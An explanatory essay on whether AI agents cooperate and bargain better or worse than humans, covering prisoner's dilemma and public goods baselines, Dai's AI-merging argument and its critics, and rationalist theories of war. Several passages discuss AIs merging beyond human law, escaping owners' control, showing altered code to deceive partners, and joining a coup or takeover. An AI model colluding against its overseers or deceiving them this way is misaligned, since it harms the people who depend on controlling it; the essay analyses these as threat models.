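# Whether AI systems might cooperate with each other less well than humans do

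## What cooperation and bargaining failure mean, and how often humans cooperate

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly deal with one another on behalf of people and companies. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from text and produce text. People usually call a language model an AI agent if it also takes actions, such as placing an order or sending an offer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives the examples of a shopping assistant from the search company Perplexity, which makes purchases for users, and new online markets in which AI agents negotiate on both sides. How much anyone gains from such dealings depends on whether the agents cooperate, meaning that they act so that all parties end up better off than if each had pursued only its own gain.

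Many writers on AI expect advanced systems to make and keep deals far more easily than people can. A skeptic could argue that AI systems will not cooperate near-perfectly, more strongly that they will do no better than humans, or most strongly that they will do worse than humans, especially when the systems differ in their training and goals. The strongest claim implies the other two, because humans are far from perfect cooperators.

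A few failed deals between capable AI systems are enough to show that those systems do not cooperate near-perfectly, but not that they do worse than people, whose deals also fail. To test that, a researcher has to have AI systems interact with each other and humans interact with each other in the same task, with the same incentives, and compare the results. The human baseline is the result that people obtain in the same or a closely matched task. An experiment in which a person plays against an AI system cannot replace this comparison, because its outcome depends on the behaviour of both players, and people may treat a machine differently from another person. Even when the payoffs in a well-matched experiment are numerically the same, it is hard to know whether the motives are, because human participants usually play for money, while a language model is only told in its instructions that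 it will receive points.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Much of the evidence comes from a few simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with A's number first in each cell. Affonso's AI models played for these same payoffs.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
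| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

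Researchers label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone, 0). *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines the games it studies by two conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With the payoffs in the table, taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

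The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Each member starts with an endowment *e* and decides how much of it, *c*, to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, which is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of members *N*, and divides the result equally among all of them, including those who paid nothing. In the notation of Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, member *i* ends up with

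(*e* − *c*ᵢ) + α(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)/*N*.

In a group of four members with 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, each token put in the pot returns only 0.4 tokens to the member who contributed it. Each member finishes with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one member contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that member finishes with 44 tokens and the others with 24.

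Repeating the game changes what a player gains by defecting, because the other player can respond by defecting in later rounds. Suppose B cooperates until A first defects, then defects in every later round. By defecting, A gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always at least one half, A scores at least as well on average by always cooperating as by defecting.

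A known last round removes this support. In the tenth of ten rounds, no later punishment is possible, so both players have the same reason to defect as in a single game. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. By this argument, called backward induction, each player earns 10 points over the ten rounds instead of the 30 they would have earned through mutual cooperation. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) state in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that constant defection is the only equilibrium in which every threat is credible, meaning that a player would carry it out.

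### Bargaining and coordination

The players in a prisoner's dilemma can easily see which joint outcome is good for both, but the parties to a bargaining problem disagree about which of several mutually beneficial agreements to choose. Suppose A and B can divide 100 if they agree on the shares, and otherwise A gets 30 from another source and B gets 20. An agreement then creates a surplus of 50 over the total they would get without one. A does at least as well by agreeing to any share of 30 or more, and B to any share of 20 or more, so they could settle on any division from 30 for A and 70 for B to 80 for A and 20 for B.

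A and B can each defend a different split. B can argue for 50–50 because it is the simplest equal division, and A can argue for 60–40 because it is proportional to their fallbacks. Dividing the surplus evenly gives 55–45. All three are reasonable, and each point that A gives up goes to B. If they insist on incompatible shares and the talks collapse, A gets 30, B gets 20, and the surplus of 50 is lost. This is a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. It can happen without cheating, since one side may have misjudged the other's fallback, or both may have committed to demands that add up to more than 100.

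Parties can also fail when their interests coincide completely. Suppose two friends agree to meet "at the station" in a town that has two, and each waits at a different one, though neither cared which they used. A single message would have solved this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, communication alone is not enough, because a player who has promised to cooperate still earns 5 by breaking the promise. It may not help much in bargaining either, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its fallback.

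The distinction matters when interpreting experiments on AI. Two agents that ruin a piece of software by editing the same file have failed to coordinate, but we learn little from this about whether they would keep a promise when doing so was against their interests. Affonso put games of cooperation, coordination and negotiation into separate groups, and found that AI models that cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained. The groups are not quite pure, though, because the coordination group includes matching pennies, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses.

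### How often humans cooperate

To compare AI models with humans, Affonso cites human baselines from several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier experiments. The best-known baseline is that people cooperate about 37% of the time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which players play only once. Affonso credits this figure to Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-analysis of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants.

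I would not lean on that number.

Gächter and colleagues reproduce a regression on Mengel's data in which the constant is also 0.370. This constant is the predicted cooperation rate for a game in which the measures of risk, temptation and gain from cooperation are all zero. The match may be a coincidence, but if Affonso's figure comes from this regression, it is not a mean cooperation rate.

Gächter and colleagues' own experiments give a better idea of the range. They varied the payoffs across eight one-shot games. Depending on the game, 28% to 49% of students at the University of Nottingham cooperated, as did 40% to 60% of workers recruited online. Among another 1,609 online workers, who each played only one game, the range was 47% to 64%. One of the eight games paid 800, 500, 200 and 20 where the payoff table has 5, 3, 1 and 0, which makes it nearly the same game on a larger scale. In that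 game, 38% of the students cooperated, compared with 40% of the online workers who played all eight games and 53% of those who played only one. An AI model that cooperated 45% of the time in this game would therefore be more or less cooperative than humans depending on which group it was compared with.

Researchers also disagree about which payoffs matter most. Mengel found that the risk of cooperating while the other player defects best explained the differences between one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues kept only the 36 games in her data that meet both of their conditions, the effect of risk was no longer significant. Their most robust finding is that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation yields a much higher payoff than mutual defection. A human cooperation rate does not carry over from one payoff table to another, or from one-shot games to repeated ones, but Affonso compares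 the one-shot figure with AI cooperation rates that come mostly from ten-round games.

People give 37.7% of their endowments on average in public goods games, according to Affonso, who cites Zelmer's (2003) *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups. Zelmer found that contributions were higher when members could communicate, when the group stayed the same throughout, and when each token returned more to the person who contributed it. Experienced participants contributed less. Contributions also tend to start fairly high and then decline over the rounds.

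Affonso gives a human cooperation rate of 10 to 20% for the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length, citing Embrey and colleagues, but the rates they report are mostly lower. They re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants, and in most versions of the game last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. First-round cooperation rose as participants gained experience in games of eight or ten rounds, although backward induction predicts defection from the start. In games of two rounds, it was close to zero. According to Embrey and colleagues, people learn to cooperate with a cooperative partner up to a certain round and to defect from then on. With more experience that round moves earlier, though often very slowly. This makes it hard to say whether a language model should be compared with novices or with experienced players. Like a novice, it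 typically has no memory of earlier matches, but its training text probably includes textbooks that explain backward induction.

The ultimatum game provides the nearest thing to a human baseline for bargaining failure. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, which agrees with Affonso's figure, and responders rejected 16% of the offers. Every rejection is a bargaining failure, since any division that gave both players something would have left both better off. These failures happen even though the game is about the simplest bargaining situation there is. Rejections were rarer when the sum or the offered share was larger.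 The game also allows only one offer, so 16% is a poor guide to how often ordinary negotiations fail.

### What supports cooperation outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments are mostly strangers who choose anonymously and cannot sign a contract. In ordinary life, people have more reasons to cooperate. A builder who cheats one customer may lose the next ten, because customers talk. Reputation therefore encourages cooperation as repeated dealings would, even between people who meet only once. Shared norms also discourage cheating without anyone enforcing them, since many people feel bad about breaking their word. Institutions are a further reason to cooperate. *Cooperation*, a section of the online textbook AI Safety Book, describes them as external coercion through enforceable rules or norms.

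A law can remove the dilemma by changing the payoffs in the table. Suppose a court reliably fines every defector 3 points. Defecting on a cooperator now brings 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting on a defector brings −2, which is less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does, even if both players are as selfish as before.

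Letting participants punish one another can also have a large effect on cooperation. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another at their own expense and a group without this option. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that contributions averaged 18.3 of 20 tokens, or about 92%, and that by the final rounds about 93% of participants had chosen the group with rewards and punishments. The 92% contribution rate is far above the 37.7% in Affonso's baseline, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

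Laboratory rates therefore probably understate how often people cooperate where courts, reputations and norms support cooperation. They may overstate it where people could gain much more by not cooperating than the few pounds or dollars at stake in an experiment. These supports may differ for AI agents. A court can hold the company behind an agent to a contract, but an agent has little reputation to lose if its owner can replace it under a new name.

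## Why AIs were expected to cooperate better than humans, and the objections

People rely on courts and reputations partly because they cannot read each other's minds or bind their future selves. AIs could do both, according to many of those who expect them to cooperate far better than people do. Much of the later discussion starts from an argument by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, who suggested that two AIs with different goals could merge into one.

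### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to gain from each other can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, which arise because managers and employees have their own interests. Dai argued that two AIs could merge without lasting agency costs by building a third AI to pursue a compromise between their goals and then handing over everything they own to it.

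He described the compromise in terms of utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. If A has the function *U*ᴬ and B has *U*ᴮ, the new AI maximises

*w* × *U*ᴬ + (1 − *w*) × *U*ᴮ,

where the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much A's goals count. Suppose A wants forests, B wants solar farms, and each owns half of a rainy valley and half of a desert. Left alone, A plants trees in the desert and B puts solar panels in the rain. An AI that cared about both goals would give the whole valley to trees and the whole desert to panels. A and B could get the same result by swapping land, but each would have to trust the other to hand over its half. After a merger, neither is left to cheat.

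A and B still have to check that the new AI will pursue the agreed compromise. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs, because they only need to check once, while the new AI is being built. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

Dai applied the idea to law in 2019. The economist Robin Hanson had argued in *Prefer Law To Values* that people should mainly want future robots to be productive and law-abiding, because people could live comfortably alongside robots that kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so nothing would hold them to the law that protects people. The announcement of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) gives a related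 reason for doubt. Rules help people because people have limited memories, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

Dai also expected AIs that coordinate well to outcompete the rest, which creates a problem for safety. An AI that lets its owners shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that does not, because its owners could later undo the compromise. Developers generally want to keep this kind of control, so the obstacle is likely to apply to most commercial agents. This is a good reason to doubt that such agents will cooperate near-perfectly, but it does not make them worse at cooperating than people, who cannot merge at all.

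### Copies, and the larger space of minds

AIs might also cooperate better without merging. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, considered copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Companies find it harder to coordinate as they grow, largely because people with different interests do not tell each other the truth. For example, a monopolist would like to charge each buyer slightly less than the most that buyer would pay, but buyers have no reason to reveal that amount. The monopolist therefore sets a single price and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Copies of one AGI would have the same or nearly the same values, so they could simply ask each other for this kind of information.

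In the discussion of Dai's argument, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that communication takes effort even among agents with shared values. At the large companies where he had worked, the problem was the size and complexity of the company's plan, which he could not easily understand, and not his own interests. Shah later came to think that conflicts of interest harm companies more than such difficulties do. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had said that even agents with identical values could coordinate poorly. When Dai asked what else would get in their way, Hanson did not explain.

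The argument from copies is easier to apply to existing systems than the argument from merging, since a developer can already run many copies of a model and update them all together. But it still requires that the copies want the same thing. Two copies with identical code have opposed interests if each wants itself to keep running. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, also raises the possibility that members of a group of AIs have conflicting goals. The argument also doesn't apply to deals between models from different companies.

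Dai also made a more general argument that doesn't depend on merging or copying. He argued that evolution has produced only a small fraction of possible minds. AI designers, or competition among AIs, will sooner or later lead to many more kinds, and some of the possible minds must be far better at coordinating than humans. Because coordination brings a competitive advantage, there will be pressure to find them. Dai admitted that designers might have to give up some of this ability to get something else they value, though he did not expect that by default.

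This seems right as a claim about what is possible. But "sooner or later" could mean a long time, and the first capable AIs could cooperate worse than people without contradicting anything Dai said.

### Dividing the gains

One commenter on Dai's 2019 argument pointed out that AIs would face bargaining problems too, just as two children fight over a toy or a married couple argue about who should do the dishes. If A and B merge, they still have to agree on *w*, the weight given to A's values. A would like *w* to be close to 1 and B would like it to be close to 0, so they would argue about weights instead of shares.

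Dai answered that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. In a large company, employees shirk and managers fight over territory. An agreement to stop would prevent a great deal of waste, but nobody can enforce one. He also suggested that AIs with access to their own utility functions could enter those functions into a formula for fair division. They would have to agree on the formula first, and each would have a reason to misreport its utility function if the others could not check it. Dai's example of two countries rolling a die instead of fighting a war works only if the loser accepts the result.

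Dai had found another difficulty with mergers weeks after proposing them. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he imagined one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example if they fight a destructive war or take half the universe each. Suppose they could merge into one AI that gives their goals equal weight and has an 80% chance of success with paperclips or a 79% chance with staples. The merged AI would always choose paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge.

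Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Other weights can make the merged AI always choose staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge, or leave the merged AI exactly indifferent. Both AIs could accept something like a coin toss, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two options. The two AIs could toss the coin first and then build a successor devoted to the winner's goal. But the loser would then have a strong reason to back out, so they would need a way to enforce the result, which the merger was partly meant to avoid.

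Dai's other example involves AIs with different beliefs. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs a dollar, which could otherwise buy 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than 2, so it tries. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying one, and leave the safe alone. Each AI therefore expects to do better alone, so they do not merge.

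A commenter on Dai's 2019 argument pointed to a way around this second difficulty, a mathematical result on machines that act for two parties with different beliefs. Such a machine should judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and over time give more weight to the party whose beliefs predict events better.

These examples accept almost all of Dai's assumptions. The AIs know their own utility functions and can build a successor, but they can still fail to agree on one, so cooperation would not be automatic. The examples don't show that AIs would do as badly as people, who face the same disputes over shares with fewer ways to settle them. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges 2021) makes the more practical argument that developers cannot prevent catastrophic bargaining failure just by giving AIs the right goals, and cannot safely leave the problem for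 the AIs to solve.

### Traits that could help or hurt

Most of the traits that set AIs apart from people could push in either direction.

| Trait | How it could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can copy itself exactly | Copies with the same goals can believe each other | A copy can break a promise and hide elsewhere |
| Others may be able to read its code and memory | It can prove what it intends and what it has done | It can show them altered code or records |
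| It may be able to rewrite its own goals | It can make itself keep a promise | It can change back after the other side has done its part |
| It may have no interest in its own wealth or status | AIs that want the same outcome need not compete over who brings it about | AIs that want different outcomes for the whole world cannot leave each other alone |
| It has no evolved social instincts | It has no inborn fear of strangers | It has no inborn tendency to trust or to feel shame |

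The last row needs a qualification for language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up human attitudes from it.

Ngo raised several of the problems in reply to Dai, beginning with the utility functions. Even if an advanced AI behaves as though it were maximising something, its goals may be stored in a neural network (a large web of numbers adjusted by training) in a form that nobody can write down. Dai replied that two AIs could instead isolate the part of each network that encodes its goals and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He expected AIs that could do this to outcompete any whose goals were too tangled with the rest of the network to isolate.

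That reply is a prediction about where competition eventually leads, and it does not apply to AIs that cannot yet find their own goals. Engineers already combine networks by averaging their internal numbers, but Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, doubts that this reliably turns two agents into one agent with both sets of goals. If Ngo is right, AIs would lack this method of cooperation just as people do, so they would be neither better nor worse than people in this respect.

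His point about punishment gives more support to the claim that AIs would cooperate less well than humans. People have bodies, which makes it hard to hide from a government or act anonymously. A program that can copy itself to any computer in the world might break an agreement and disappear, so AIs could lack the threat of punishment that helps people cooperate. But this applies mainly to AIs that have escaped their owners' control, since a court can still pursue the company behind any other agent. Better inspection would also help, since nobody needs to threaten a partner whose code shows that it will keep its word.

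A similar dispute arises over the power to rewrite goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AGI that promises to reward a person called Alice if she treats it well. Once she has, the AGI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so the AGI ends up worse off than if it could have made a binding promise. If it could visibly change its utility function so that it would lose more by breaking its word than by giving the reward, Alice could trust it, and the AGI would do better even by its original goals.

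This works only if Alice can observe the change at least partly. Otherwise the ability to change goals counts against the AI because, as Miller and colleagues note, others will trust an agent's reputation less if it could become a different agent tomorrow. People cannot rewrite their characters overnight, so their past conduct is a fairly good guide to how they will act. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, superintelligent AIs form alliances and spend much of their new resources on appearing trustworthy, whether or not they are. An AI with changeable goals could therefore be a better or worse partner than any person, depending on what others can observe.

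Ngo also argues that AIs could have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking than people, which would make them less predictable to each other and leave them with less common ground. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson answers a similar worry about robots by saying that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with those who differ from them. He adds that both sides must be similar enough to use these methods. Language models trained on much the same human text probably are similar enough, but two AIs trained separately in simulated worlds, with no human language, might not be. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for AIs unlike those that companies now sell, and it would be weaker if very different AIs could inspect each other well enough to predict what the other would do.

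Another commenter questioned whether competition favours cooperation at all. Animals fight, even though cooperating would save the resources they use in fighting, because an individual does better still by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with a mechanism that ensures it is mutual, such as a jointly built successor. The objection still holds where no such mechanism exists. But humans evolved under the same pressure, so the objection is no reason to expect AIs to do worse than humans, unless their training rewards taking advantage of others more than human life does. That might happen if a company trains agents to win negotiations for paying customers.

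### Can AIs read each other?

Much of the case for AI cooperation depends on AIs being able to inspect each other. Jonathan Paulson questioned whether they would be good at this in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023). He compared an AI reading another's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, would have to advance much further before anyone could read intentions from them. An AI could instead run a copy of its partner in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and see what it does. Paulson expected this to be hard for AIs for the same reasons it is hard for people. One such reason is that the copy may behave well only because it recognises the test.

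He also questioned the idea that AIs will have similar aims because developers train them in similar ways. Humans, he wrote, are shaped in even more similar ways, since they share a body plan, an evolutionary history and usually some form of childhood, but they still fight wars.

The comparison with brain scans somewhat understates how well AIs can be inspected. A brain scan is blurred, while a copy of a network's numbers is exact, and its holder can run it on any input as often as they like. Game theorists have shown that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But it is hard to understand the code and to verify that the other side is actually running it. A commenter on Dai's argument suggested that an AI might choose which code to show based on what would make the other side do what the AI wants. Companies that keep their models secret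 are also unlikely to let a competitor's agent inspect them.

Paulson's comparison between AIs and people also depends on which AIs he means. Copies of the same model are more alike than identical twins, but models from different developers may well have less in common than two strangers do. Experiments can test this second claim.

Several people answered Paulson's question. Adele Lopez argued that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and would be clever enough to overcome the obstacles. This assumes that a way past the obstacles exists and that intelligence will find it, but people who ruin negotiations by exaggerating are not usually stupid. Dai replied that an AI that keeps improving itself is likely to end up with stable, explicit values, partly because they protect it from manipulation and partly because they make coordination easier.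 He added that even AIs without such values could negotiate and build a successor together. He thought this would be much easier for them than the nearest human equivalent, which he suggested might be having and raising children together.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued instead that AIs might take control from people without coordinating especially well, since the Spanish conquistadors conquered large parts of the Americas while fighting each other. Similarly, according to a comment in the discussion of Hanson's *Why not wait on AI risk*, AIs that coordinate only as well as humans would probably still join a coup once it had a high chance of success. These arguments are reasons not to take comfort from poor cooperation among AIs, but they leave open Paulson's question of whether AIs would cooperate poorly.

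Kokotajlo also asked what would happen if the world ran on billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and the copies decided they should be in charge. Paulson doubted that they would decide anything together. He thought that cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself was not trivial, and he expected most of the copies to end up working for whichever people had created them or worked with them most closely.

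Another participant did not confidently expect coordination from AIs at around the human level, but expected vastly superhuman AIs to be better at both sandboxing and transparency. Paulson's doubts are probably best read in the same way, as support for the claim that AIs might do no better than humans while they cannot understand each other's internals. Those doubts weaken as AIs gain that understanding. A clever AI might still learn to trick a simpler one into going along with it, which could look like cooperation from outside even though only one of them would gain.

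### Gradual improvement

Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than humans do, but he denies that this follows automatically from greater intelligence. He expects the ability to grow gradually and to vary between AIs. In his view, people will hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, and still very far from perfect. He also thinks that if AIs did begin to combine into larger agents, people would have warning and could respond before the harm became extreme.

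An opponent replied that gradual growth can still end with AIs that act as a single agent. Barnett does not rule this out. His claim is about timing, and he would leave the problem to the more intelligent agents of the future. Another critic found this too optimistic and asked how anyone could know that a solution would still exist once people had given up control. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to about how well AIs will cooperate. Barnett's forecast supports the claim that AIs will not cooperate near-perfectly during the period that concerns him most. It counts against the claim that they will do no better than humans, since he expects them to cooperate slightly better by the time of the handover.

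Better coordination also does not necessarily mean fewer conflicts. One commenter on Dai's 2019 argument noted that farmers could organise punitive expeditions on a scale that would have bewildered hunter-gatherers, and that European powers divided up much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. Both farmers and European powers coordinated well enough to overwhelm less organised groups, but never well enough to stop fighting among themselves. The commenter suggested that more capable groups may also face harder problems, because their world is larger and more complex. AIs could then outperform people at every task both attempt, yet often fail at deals that people would never have tried to make.

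## Deals lost to private information and unenforceable promises

Wars usually leave both sides worse off than if they had agreed on the same outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments would not make that agreement. He set aside wars that result from leaders' biases, and wars that leaders start because soldiers and citizens suffer the consequences. The remaining causes do not depend on human weaknesses, so greater intelligence would not necessarily protect AIs from them.

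### Why a settlement should be possible

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 20. A would win a war with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side 1. On average, A would get 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 by fighting, and B would get 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. Any split that gives A between 17 and 19 leaves B between 1 and 3, so neither side would do better by fighting.

More generally, if the prize is worth *V*, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A the amount *a* and B the amount *b*, then A's share can be anything from *pV* − *a* to *pV* + *b*. This range is *a* + *b* wide, which is the total cost of the war. An online essay, *The Puzzle of War*, gives a more even example, in which the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning 10 million gold pieces and war costs each side 2 million. The stronger side's share could be anything from 4 to 8 million. The calculation assumes that both sides care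 only about their average result. A party that enjoyed gambling might prefer the war.

Fearon argued that several popular explanations of war do not show why states fight when they could settle. One is that no world government stops states from attacking each other. This explains why A can fight, but not why it would choose an average of 17 from fighting over a guaranteed 18 from settling. Another is that the attacker expects to gain more than it spends, but A would gain even more from the settlement.

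He found two explanations that do work. The parties may hide the information they need to find a settlement, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep one. He was less convinced by a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, because the parties can usually take turns, draw lots or pay compensation.

### Hidden information

Dai points out that a monopolist loses sales because buyers hide what they would pay. For example, a seller with no costs faces a buyer who values the good at either 100 or 40, with equal chance, and only the buyer knows which. If the seller asks for 100, the buyer accepts half the time, and the seller earns 50 on average. If the seller asks for 40, the buyer always accepts, and the seller earns 40. A rational seller therefore asks for 100 and loses half the deals, although each lost deal would have created a gain of 40.

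Talking does not help, because a buyer who values the good at 100 would claim to value it at only 40. The seller also cannot easily start at 100 and cut the price after a refusal, because buyers who expected the cut would refuse at first even if they valued the good at 100.

The same thing can happen before a war. Suppose A has a secret weapon that gives it a 90% chance of winning, but B thinks the chances are even. A expects 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 from fighting and B expects 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9, and neither will accept a deal worth less to it than fighting. Together they demand at least 26, but the prize is worth only 20. A could tell B about the weapon, but a weaker A would say the same thing to get a better deal, so B has little reason to believe it. If A proves its claim by showing the weapon, B may find a defence against it.

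A better procedure could save the deals lost in the seller's case. If a law fixed the price at 39, both kinds of buyer would buy. This works because everyone knows that the good is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can do as well when it is uncertain whether a sale is worth making.

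Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible good. Each party knows what the good is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so sometimes the buyer values the good more and sometimes the seller does. Both parties care only about their average gain in money, and each will misreport its value if doing so increases that gain. Under these conditions, no procedure, including haggling, sealed bids and mediation, can ensure that the good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless the procedure forces someone to take part or an outsider contributes money.

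Suppose a good is worth 30 to the seller and 70 to the buyer. A procedure can encourage both to be honest by charging the buyer whatever value the seller reports and paying the seller whatever value the buyer reports, since neither can then get a better price by lying. But the buyer pays 30 and the seller receives 70, so somebody else has to supply the other 40. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every procedure that secures all the worthwhile trades has a shortfall on average if both parties take part willingly.

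If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, even the best procedure without outside money allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. About 44% of the worthwhile trades do not happen. Most of these would have brought small gains, so the parties lose about 16% of the total gain available.

The proof does not depend on the traders being human. It assumes that they reason perfectly, so making them more intelligent would not remove the loss. It also assumes that they lie whenever lying benefits them. People who dislike lying can do better than the theorem's limit, and so could AIs trained to be honest. An AI trained only to get its owner the best price might therefore lose deals that two honest people would have made.

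We can't infer from any of this how often deals will fail. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Countries nearly always have military secrets, but they are usually at peace. The theory shows that rational AIs could lose good deals, so we can't be certain that they would cooperate almost perfectly. To compare their failure rate with people's, we would need to know how much each side hides and how well the other can check.

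### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some agreements need no enforcement. If A and B split the prize 18 to 2, A could later attack to get the rest, but it would be trading a guaranteed 18 for an average of 17, so it keeps the agreement out of self-interest. Problems arise when the agreement itself, or the passage of time, changes what a party could gain by fighting.

Dai gives an example of how unenforceable promises can prevent a deal. Countries A and B both know that A would win a war between them with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B unless one particular number comes up. But if that number comes up, A can attack anyway and still have a 90% chance of winning. This raises A's overall chance of taking over B from 90% to 99% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9), so B has good reason not to roll the die. B could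 instead submit in return for compensation for the one-in-ten chance it gives up, but A could take the compensation back once it rules B.

A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose A and B are equally strong this year, but from next year A would win a war with probability 0.9. The prize yields 2 this year and 18 afterwards, and war still reduces each side's payoff by 1. If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9. If B waits, A could expect 0.9 × 18 − 1 = 15.2 from fighting, so A will leave B at most 2.8 of the remaining 18. B would then get at most 4.8 in total, even if it received all of this year's 2. B therefore attacks now, and each side expects 9, although an even split would have given each 10. A would be willing to promise that split today, but it would gain by breaking the promise next year.

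A side may attack pre-emptively even when neither side's long-term strength is changing. Suppose whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.8. Striking first is then worth 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15. No division of 20 can give both sides 15, so at least one side always gains by striking first. If striking first raised the chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.52, it would be worth 9.4, and an even split of 10 each would hold.

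Powell (2006) argued that preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power that makes earlier promises worthless. A concession can itself cause such a shift, for example when a country gives up territory it needs for its defence. An AI that gave up computing power to settle a dispute could be in a similar position.

Shifts in power may be larger between AIs than between countries. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that AI abilities can jump when developers add data and computing power, and might grow even faster if AIs improve themselves. The paper is about war between AIs and humanity, but its argument also applies to two AIs that improve at different speeds. It does not apply if they improve at the same speed, and it matters less where courts can enforce contracts against the companies behind the agents.

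Without enforcement, even agents with nearly the same goals can do badly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower choice. An agent's payoff is the service's quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 each. Backward induction in the prisoner's dilemma is a similar chain of reasoning, and people often cooperate in spite of it. An AI that followed such reasoning more strictly than people do would cooperate less.

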